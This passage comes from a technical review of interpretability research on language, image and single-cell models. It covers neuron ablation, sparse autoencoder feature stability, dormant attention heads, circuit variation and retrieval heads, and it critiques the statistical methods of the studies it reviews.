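| Tiny | 0.4 million | −2.9 | −2.4 |
| Small | 3.2 million | −1.9 | −4.9 |
| Base | 18.9 million | +1.9 | −2.4 |
| Medium | 56.7 million | +14.4 | −4.9 |
| Pythia | 70 million | −8.3 | |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | −9.4 | −0.5 |
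| Pythia | 160 million | −1.5 | |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| Pythia | 410 million | +0.5 | −1.2 |

The changes are in points on a 100-point scale, and each applies only to questions about that semantic role. Parameter counts for the first four models exclude embeddings. Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that agent neurons help small models and interfere in larger ones, while time neurons matter at every size. The fading of the agent neurons' benefit with size is fairly well supported, because it appears within each of the three families. The reversal from helping to interfering is not well supported, because the +14.4 comes from a single run and the positive value in Pythia is smaller than its margin of error.

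The fading may also be partly an artefact of the test, which removes twenty neurons at every model size. That is about 4% of a layer in the smallest model and 0.7% in the 57-million-parameter one. The effect of the time neurons in GPT-2 grew with model size, though, which is evidence against this explanation.

Griffiths and Musolesi also removed whole attention and feed-forward layers one at a time. On average, 2.3 of the 4 layers in their smallest model accounted for 80% of the total effect, compared with 21.3 of 48 in GPT-2 medium. The share of layers needed fell from 58% to 44%, so the larger model is more concentrated by that measure, although they interpret the result as a shift from concentrated to distributed processing.

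### Learned features and the problem of the dictionary

If features are spread over many neurons, comparing single neurons will miss most of what two networks share. Researchers can compare learned features instead, but sparse autoencoders also vary from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*) trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order but different starting weights. They paired the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 on both the input and output sides. Only 42% of the features were shared, and the figure was 30% for Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features.

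These percentages depend on the dictionaries as much as on the model. Paulo and Belrose found that the overlap falls as dictionaries grow and rises with longer training. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) confirms the effect of training. At a stricter cosine threshold of 0.9, the overlap was about 20% for a dictionary of 16,384 features after 200 million training examples, compared with 31% for a dictionary of 2,048 features after 100 million.

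Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Descriptions of unstable features often mentioned fragments of words, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases and grammatical constructions. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower activity.

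The unstable features weren't random, however, because as a group they covered nearly the same directions in every dictionary. A feature that fails to reappear may therefore belong to one of several equally good ways to divide the same space.

Comparisons between networks need the overlap between dictionaries trained on the same network as a baseline. If two dictionaries trained on one network share 42% of their features, a 42% match between two different networks is no evidence that the networks differ.

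### Transformers and Mamba

Mamba is a state-space model and has no attention heads. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers via Sparse Autoencoders* (Oruganti, 2026) compared learned features from Mamba and Pythia on 10 million tokens of Wikipedia. It used Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both features are active divided by the number on which at least one is. Almost all of Mamba's features (99.98%) had a counterpart in Pythia with a similarity above 0.35. Some of the few exceptions mark the ends of documents, and Oruganti suggests that they reset Mamba's memory.

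A similarity of 0.35 is a loose match. Two features that are each active on 1,000 tokens reach it if they share 519 of them, which leaves 481 tokens where each is active and the other is not. Features that are active very often can also match by chance. If two unrelated features are each active on 60% of tokens, their expected similarity is 0.43.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) comes to nearly the opposite conclusion. It compared Mamba with a transformer and found an activation similarity of 0.78 but a functional similarity of 0.23, and only 5% of features could be transferred between them. Both studies found similar activity, but their conclusions differ because a feature can be active on the same words in both networks and still have different effects on what follows, which measuring the overlap in activity can't detect.

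Some circuits seem to carry over between architectures as procedures. *Towards Universality* (2024) finds that Mamba performs induction by a mechanism similar to a transformer's, with slight differences in implementation. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) partly traces how a 370-million-parameter Mamba solves the task with Mary and John, using tools adapted from work on transformers. A list of roles would include Mamba's version of induction only if it defined the role as finding an earlier occurrence and copying what followed, rather than as a type of attention head.

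### Branches in image models and hubs in cell models

Some image networks split a layer into branches that can't exchange information until they rejoin. AlexNet's first two layers have two such branches. One learned mostly black-and-white edge detectors and the other mostly colour detectors, without being designed to. According to *Branch Specialization* (2021), the same division appears when AlexNet is retrained, in other architectures with a similar split, and in networks trained on photographs of places.

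Later layers specialise too. In one layer of InceptionV1, all nine detectors for black-and-white versus colour lie in a branch with 32 of the 256 neurons. If neurons were assigned at random, the probability of this would be about

$$\left(\tfrac{32}{256}\right)^9 \approx 7 \times 10^{-9}$$

In the next layer, all 30 curve-related neurons are in the corresponding branch. These branches have larger windows than their neighbours, which might suit curves, but window size doesn't explain why colour detectors are concentrated in this kind of branch in one layer and curve-related neurons in the next.

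The division also appears in versions of InceptionV1 with ordinary, unbranched first layers, where the biggest difference in how neurons connect to the next layer is again between colour and black and white. Branches therefore seem to expose a division that training produces anyway. But the neurons on both sides are detectors, so the recurring division is in what neurons detect, not in their functional role.

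Geneformer and scGPT, transformers trained on gene activity in single cells, let us test whether the same roles appear outside text and images. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) switched off learned features one at a time and counted how many features in later layers changed. In Geneformer, some first-layer features acted as hubs, and the largest affected 8,028 later features. Near the end of the model, some features in layer 16 responded to as many as 93 of the 120 features switched off. Early features seem to broadcast information and late ones to integrate it, which would tie these roles to depth.

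Much of this pattern follows from counting, though. A feature in layer 0 has 17 later layers to affect, while one in layer 15 has only two:

| Layer of the feature | Later layers | Later features affected, on average | Average per later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 2,459 | 145 |
| 5 | 12 | 1,389 | 116 |
| 11 | 6 | 1,033 | 172 |
| 15 | 2 | 615 | 308 |

Late features have the widest influence relative to the number of layers after them. A feature's layer also limits how many of the 120 tested features it can respond to. A feature in layer 16 can respond to all of them because they all come before it, while one in layer 3 can respond to only 30. The hubs also differ between the two models. In scGPT, the most widely connected features are in layer 4.

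Geneformer and scGPT do agree on the sign of most effects. Switching a feature off lowered the activity of later features in 80% to 89% of cases in Geneformer and 66% in scGPT. Kendiukhov calls these connections inhibitory, but they are excitatory in the usual sense, because removing one feature lowers the activity of another. They aren't evidence that most units act as vetoes.

### How far shared data and shared design explain recurrence

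Some roles, such as attention heads mixing context and last-layer neurons writing to the output, recur because the architecture requires them. First-layer neurons receive little besides the current token and whatever the first attention heads have gathered, so token detectors are the obvious thing for them to learn. We would learn little about what training does from this kind of recurrence.

Similar training data probably explains much of the recurring content. ImageNet and the collection of places differ in subject, but both consist of photographs, in which colour and brightness vary in similar ways. At least one published Mamba model was trained on the Pile, the text collection used for Pythia, so any overlap in what the two detect might come from the shared text.

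The five copies of GPT-2 medium share the same training data and design, yet about 99% of their neurons have no close match across copies. The proportions of prediction and suppression neurons at each depth are nonetheless similar. The design doesn't require suppression neurons to come last, so this pattern is the best candidate for a distribution of roles that training itself produces. However, GPT-2 and Pythia have similar designs, and a change in design can move a role. For example, depletion neurons lie early in GPT-2 but late in gated models.

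Comparing Xu's three models isn't enough to separate these causes. The share of heads that mainly attend to the first token is 54% in Pythia 1B, 78% in OLMo and 68% in OLMoE. Xu attributes the gap between Pythia and OLMo to their training text, but the two models also differ in design. OLMo and OLMoE share their training text and most of their design, but any difference between them could still be due to chance in a single run.

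Training several copies of each design on each collection of text would settle this, but it would take a lot of compute. A smaller first step would be to run Xu's tests on the five existing copies of GPT-2 medium, using tasks that the model can do. If one copy relied on name-mover heads and another on previous-token heads, differences in data or design would not be needed to explain the contrast between Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE.

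## How the mix of roles changes with the input and the task

A trained network has the same weights, neurons and attention heads whether it processes a novel or a computer program, but how much it relies on each neuron and head varies. Whether the mix of roles also varies depends on whether one counts the neurons and heads in each role or adds up how much the network relies on them.

### Counting units and weighing their use

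One can measure a role's concentration by the share of units that have it, or by the share of the work that those units do. If unit $i$ is active on a fraction $a_i$ of tokens and has an average effect $e_i$ when active, the use-weighted share of role $r$ is

$$U_r = \frac{\sum_{i \in r} a_i e_i}{\sum_{\text{all } i} a_i e_i}$$

Imagine a layer with 30 gates and 970 detectors, where every active neuron has an effect of 1. The detectors are active on 8.8% of tokens in any text, but the gates' activity depends on the kind of text:

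| Text | Gates active on | Work by gates | Work by detectors | Gates' share of neurons | Gates' share of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 10% | 3 | 85 | 3% | 3% |
| Fiction | 50% | 15 | 85 | 3% | 15% |
| Contracts | 90% | 27 | 85 | 3% | 24% |

A count of the units in each role changes with the input only if researchers relabel the units for each input. If each unit is instead weighted by how much it is used, a role's share changes with the input even when every label stays fixed. The two measures can differ widely. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of explained prompts that grammar groups cover is about five times their share of all groups.

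The use-weighted share also depends on how one measures effect. The five neurons that push GPT-2 small towards common words on difficult tokens account for a large share of the last layer's effect by output size but almost none by ablation. Ablating units one at a time would also give almost no share to the six neurons that favour a vowel after "an". Ablating all the units with a role together is safer, but the shares of different roles then needn't add up to 100%.

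### Heads that are active on one kind of text and dormant on another

In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) first used a toy model with one attention head and one feed-forward layer to study how the head's use changes. The model learned to predict the next character in sequences built from 64 different characters. After most characters, the next one followed the letter-pair frequencies of a sample of Shakespeare. After "t", "e" or a space, the next character repeated the one before that, so "ht" was followed by another "h".

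On those three characters, the head attended to the previous position and copied the character there. On the other 61, it put most of its attention on the marker at the start of the text, which contributes almost nothing. Removing the head ruined the copying but didn't affect the letter-pair predictions. Those predictions failed when the feed-forward layer was removed, though much of the copying survived. Guo and colleagues call a head active on a token if it adds a lot to the residual stream there, and dormant if it adds very little.

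They also explain why training produces this behaviour. If the feed-forward layer already predicts the next character well, anything the head copies makes the prediction worse. Training can silence the head by raising the start marker's score or by shrinking what the marker contributes, and each change makes the other more useful. In a simplified version of the model, the marker's score grows as half the logarithm of training time if its contribution stays constant. Training therefore keeps silencing the head more strongly long after the model has learned the task.

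Guo and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in Llama 2 7B. One head in layer 16 attended mostly to the start marker on Wikipedia articles, but to other tokens on computer code from GitHub. Silencing it made predictions much worse on code but had little effect on Wikipedia. Many other heads depend on the context, but the researchers chose this one because the condition is easy to state. The experiment doesn't show what the head does, since code differs from prose in punctuation, indentation and the number of names it repeats.

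Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested 14 Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. For each question in a multiple-choice exam, they simultaneously silenced all the heads that seemed inactive on that question. On average, they could silence more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within one percentage point of normal.

Of the twelve methods compared for identifying inactive heads, the best for most models divides the average size of a head's output by the average for its layer. Attention to the first token is less reliable and would have missed over 7% of the inactive heads, because a head can also produce almost nothing by spreading its weight over several tokens with small value vectors. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports a similar difficulty, since punctuation can act as a local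 sink. In DeepSeek-V4, which has a built-in sink, the first token can still receive substantial attention.

An average of 12% dormant heads per question could mean that the same 12% are dormant on every question, or that every head is dormant on about one question in eight. Only the second case resembles the Llama head. Telling the two apart requires knowing how often the same heads are dormant on different questions.

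### Assigning roles on the task's own inputs

If a head's activity depends on the text, its label should come from the texts one wants to explain. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) followed this rule for five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their task, the model sees five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and should answer with the target.

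They labelled all 1,088 heads by what each one attends to from the last position, where the model makes its prediction. A head counts as a sink head if it puts over 30% of its weight on the first token, as a previous-token head if it puts over 20% on the token before, and as an induction head if it puts over 15% on the earlier occurrence of the current word. After each score is divided by its cut-off, the highest generally also has to be at least 1.5 times the second highest. They labelled most of the remaining heads "diffuse".

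| Pythia model | Sink | Diffuse | Previous-token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 35.4% | 35.4% | 22.9% | 6.2% |
| 160M | 56.9% | 25.7% | 13.9% | 3.5% |
| 410M | 62.8% | 28.9% | 6.2% | 2.1% |
| 1B | 56.2% | 32.0% | 8.6% | 3.1% |
| 1.4B | 67.2% | 26.6% | 4.4% | 1.8% |

The induction test is unusual because a standard induction head attends to the token after the earlier occurrence, which in this task is the answer. When Makou and colleagues switched to the standard test, 86.9% of heads kept their label. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because most of it comes from sink and diffuse heads, whose labels depend little on the definition of induction. About 143 heads changed label, although only about 27 originally had the induction label.

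The labels were similar for rare and common words. However, 13% to 23% of heads changed label when Makou and colleagues drew a new sample of the same kind of words. To show that heads change roles between, say, prose and code, researchers would need to find a larger share of heads changing label than this.

Sink heads are two thirds of the heads in the largest model but a much smaller share of the copying mechanism. Makou and colleagues traced which connections the model needs for each kind of word, and used the term "universal core" for the connections needed for every kind. In all five models, the odds that a head was a sink head were 62% to 90% lower inside this core than outside it.

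Even so, a sink head isn't necessarily dormant. Cutting all the sink heads' connections in the circuits lowered accuracy from 90% to 22% in Pythia 160M and from 96% to 77% in Pythia 410M, although cutting the same number of random connections lowered it more. A head that attends mostly to the first token from the last position may still contribute at earlier positions, or through the rest of its attention weight.

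### Circuits that change while the core stays

Makou and colleagues wanted to know whether a model uses different circuits for rare and common words. They used an automated search that deletes a connection whenever doing so barely changes the model's output. They ran it on five models, using three samples from each of four ranges of word frequency and one mixed condition, which gave 75 circuits.

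In Pythia 1.4B, nearly all the variation between circuits for different frequency ranges came from the search itself. These circuits had only 36.6% of their combined connections in common, which made them look specialised, but two circuits for the same range had only 38.5% in common. If several routes through the network can do the same job, small differences between samples determine which route remains after the deletions.

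Makou and colleagues also tested what the variable connections do. Connections found for only one condition achieved almost nothing alone. When added to the universal core, they raised accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on their own condition. In every model above 70M parameters, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions performed essentially as well as a full circuit.

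A method that never finds real differences would give the same result, so the search was also tested on a task with two rules. The first token of the prompt determines whether a tiny transformer should copy an answer from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table. In six trained models, removing attention heads from the later layers impaired copying but not recall, while removing the feed-forward parts of those layers impaired recall but not copying. The search also detected this difference. The circuits it found for different rules overlapped by only 21%, compared with 79% for the same rule, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

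The two experiments are good evidence that the roles a network uses depend more on the computation a task requires than on the statistics of its words. A single token was enough to move the critical work from context mixers to feed-forward layers, while a large change in word frequency left the mechanism unchanged. The frequency result comes mainly from a task of copying random words, though a smaller replication with subject-verb agreement supports it. Makou and colleagues also didn't check whether features inside a head or neuron layer specialise.

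The models reached their final prediction later for rare words (78% to 90% of their depth) than for common ones (61% to 72%). The cause is unclear, but the difference means that a profile of when layers do their work, measured on one kind of text, may not hold for another.

### Retrieval heads that change while the model writes

The usual list of retrieval heads comes from averages over many texts. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) instead measured every head at each step as the model generated its answer. The heads' scores and the number of heads retrieving both fluctuated from step to step. The heads active at a given step didn't always match the 20 with the highest average scores, and retrieval over a whole answer involved a wider set of heads.

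Some fluctuation is inevitable, because the score at one step is a single observation. The standard cut-off of 0.01 also makes fluctuation likely, because a head could meet that cut-off by copying one word of a 100-word passage and doing nothing useful for the other 99. Such a head's activity would change a lot during an answer even though its role stayed the same.

The language of the text also affects which heads retrieve. Patel and colleagues found that 57.6% of the retrieval heads in Qwen2.5-7B work in all five languages they tested, and 13.3% in only one. In the smaller Phi-3.5, the shares were 41.5% and 25.9%, and most of the single-language heads were for English. They found a rough link between how much non-English text a model saw in training and how many of its heads work in every language. The low cut-off for counting a head as a retrieval head probably exaggerates the division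 between languages, because a head that scores 0.011 in English and 0.009 in Swahili counts as an English head.

*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) changed only the form of the information. Wang, Li and colleagues hid a six-digit number in a video, either spoken or shown on screen for a second, and asked models that process sound and video what the number was. For each head, they measured attention from the question to the number and subtracted the attention the head gave the number when the question was uninformative.

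Of the 5% of heads with the highest retrieval scores, 69% to 83% were the same for speech and for on-screen text. In every model, fewer than one head in ten accounted for half of the total positive score, so retrieval is far more concentrated than the number of heads with a positive score would suggest. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, removing the top 5% cut accuracy on spoken numbers from 98.3% to zero, while removing random heads left it at 96.9%.

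The agreement was lower when the hidden item was a natural image instead of digits. Wang and colleagues conclude that what a model has to find matters more than whether the input is audio or visual. That seems plausible, but the natural images came from a different benchmark, so other differences between the tests could also contribute to the lower agreement.

### Neurons for text and for images

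Many image-reading models start as language models and are then trained further on pictures with text. In *NeuPAT*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied which neurons such a model uses for text and which it uses for images. They scored each neuron's importance separately for text and images by multiplying the size of its output weights by its typical activation. In each layer, they then compared the smallest set of neurons that accounted for 80% of the total text score with the corresponding set for images.

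In most layers, about 45% of neurons were in both sets, so each set contained about 65% of the layer. Two unrelated sets of that size would overlap by $0.65 \times 0.65$, or 42%:

| Neurons important for | Reported share | Share if the sets were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Both | about 45% | 42% |
| Text only | about 20% | 23% |
| Images only | about 20% | 23% |
| Neither | about 15% | 12% |

The shares are therefore weak evidence that the model has a large common core. They suggest that a neuron's importance for text barely predicts its importance for images, and they depend on the choice of an 80% cut-off.

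The labels still helped predict how changing a neuron during training would affect the model. Jin and colleagues froze the text neurons while training on images, allowed only limited changes to the shared neurons and let the rest change freely. The resulting model averaged 54.4 on three language tests and 72.7 on three image tests, compared with 50.3 and 70.6 when they assigned neurons to groups of the same sizes at random.

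However, the four groups are based on which input a neuron matters for, not on what it does. Each group could contain both detectors and gates, so these results don't show whether the balance between the two differs between text and images.

### One role that is sometimes unused, or several roles

A unit that behaves differently on different inputs may have one role that it performs only on some inputs, or it may have several roles. If each unit has one role, researchers can label it once, and only its use varies with the input. If units have several roles, a label has to specify both the unit and the kind of input, and the share of units with a given role depends on the input.

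The toy model's head clearly fits the first reading because it either copies or does nothing. Some results from real models fit too. Makou and colleagues describe a study by Franco and colleagues in which the same name-mover head carried entirely different internal signals for differently worded prompts but kept its general role. They also describe a study of Llama 2 7B, which found that the same induction-like heads serve several steps of a chain of reasoning, including copying and making decisions.

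Other evidence suggests that a single head can have several roles. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* reports that researchers examined the ten main learned features of each head in GPT-2 small and judged that only about 10% of heads do a single task. Others found features unrelated to induction in the output of induction heads. However, a head can do several tasks with one role, as when it copies names in one text and dates in another. Oskin's finding that most heads in Mistral-7B spread their attention over many operations is stronger evidence for several roles, because he sorted attention by operation instead of by task.

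A head's average score doesn't show whether it has one role or several. A head with an average induction score of 0.3 could give induction all its weight on three texts in ten and be dormant on the other seven, or it could give 30% to induction and 70% to the previous token on every text. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the head on each token, discarding the tokens where its output is very small, and comparing what it does on the rest. A head with one role will perform the same operation wherever it is active, while the operation of a head with several will differ between tokens or kinds of text. The list of operations has to be fixed before the measurement.

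Attention patterns alone might miss a difference in what the head copies, so the comparison also needs an intervention. Researchers could replace the head with a simple rule for its supposed role, such as copying whatever followed the last occurrence of the current word and otherwise adding nothing. If that is all the head does, the model's predictions should hardly change on any kind of text, including kinds that weren't used to choose the label. If the head has another role, predictions should get worse mainly on texts where that role matters. The Llama 2 head that is active on code would be a good first case, since researchers know when it matters but haven't yet shown whether it does one thing on code or several.
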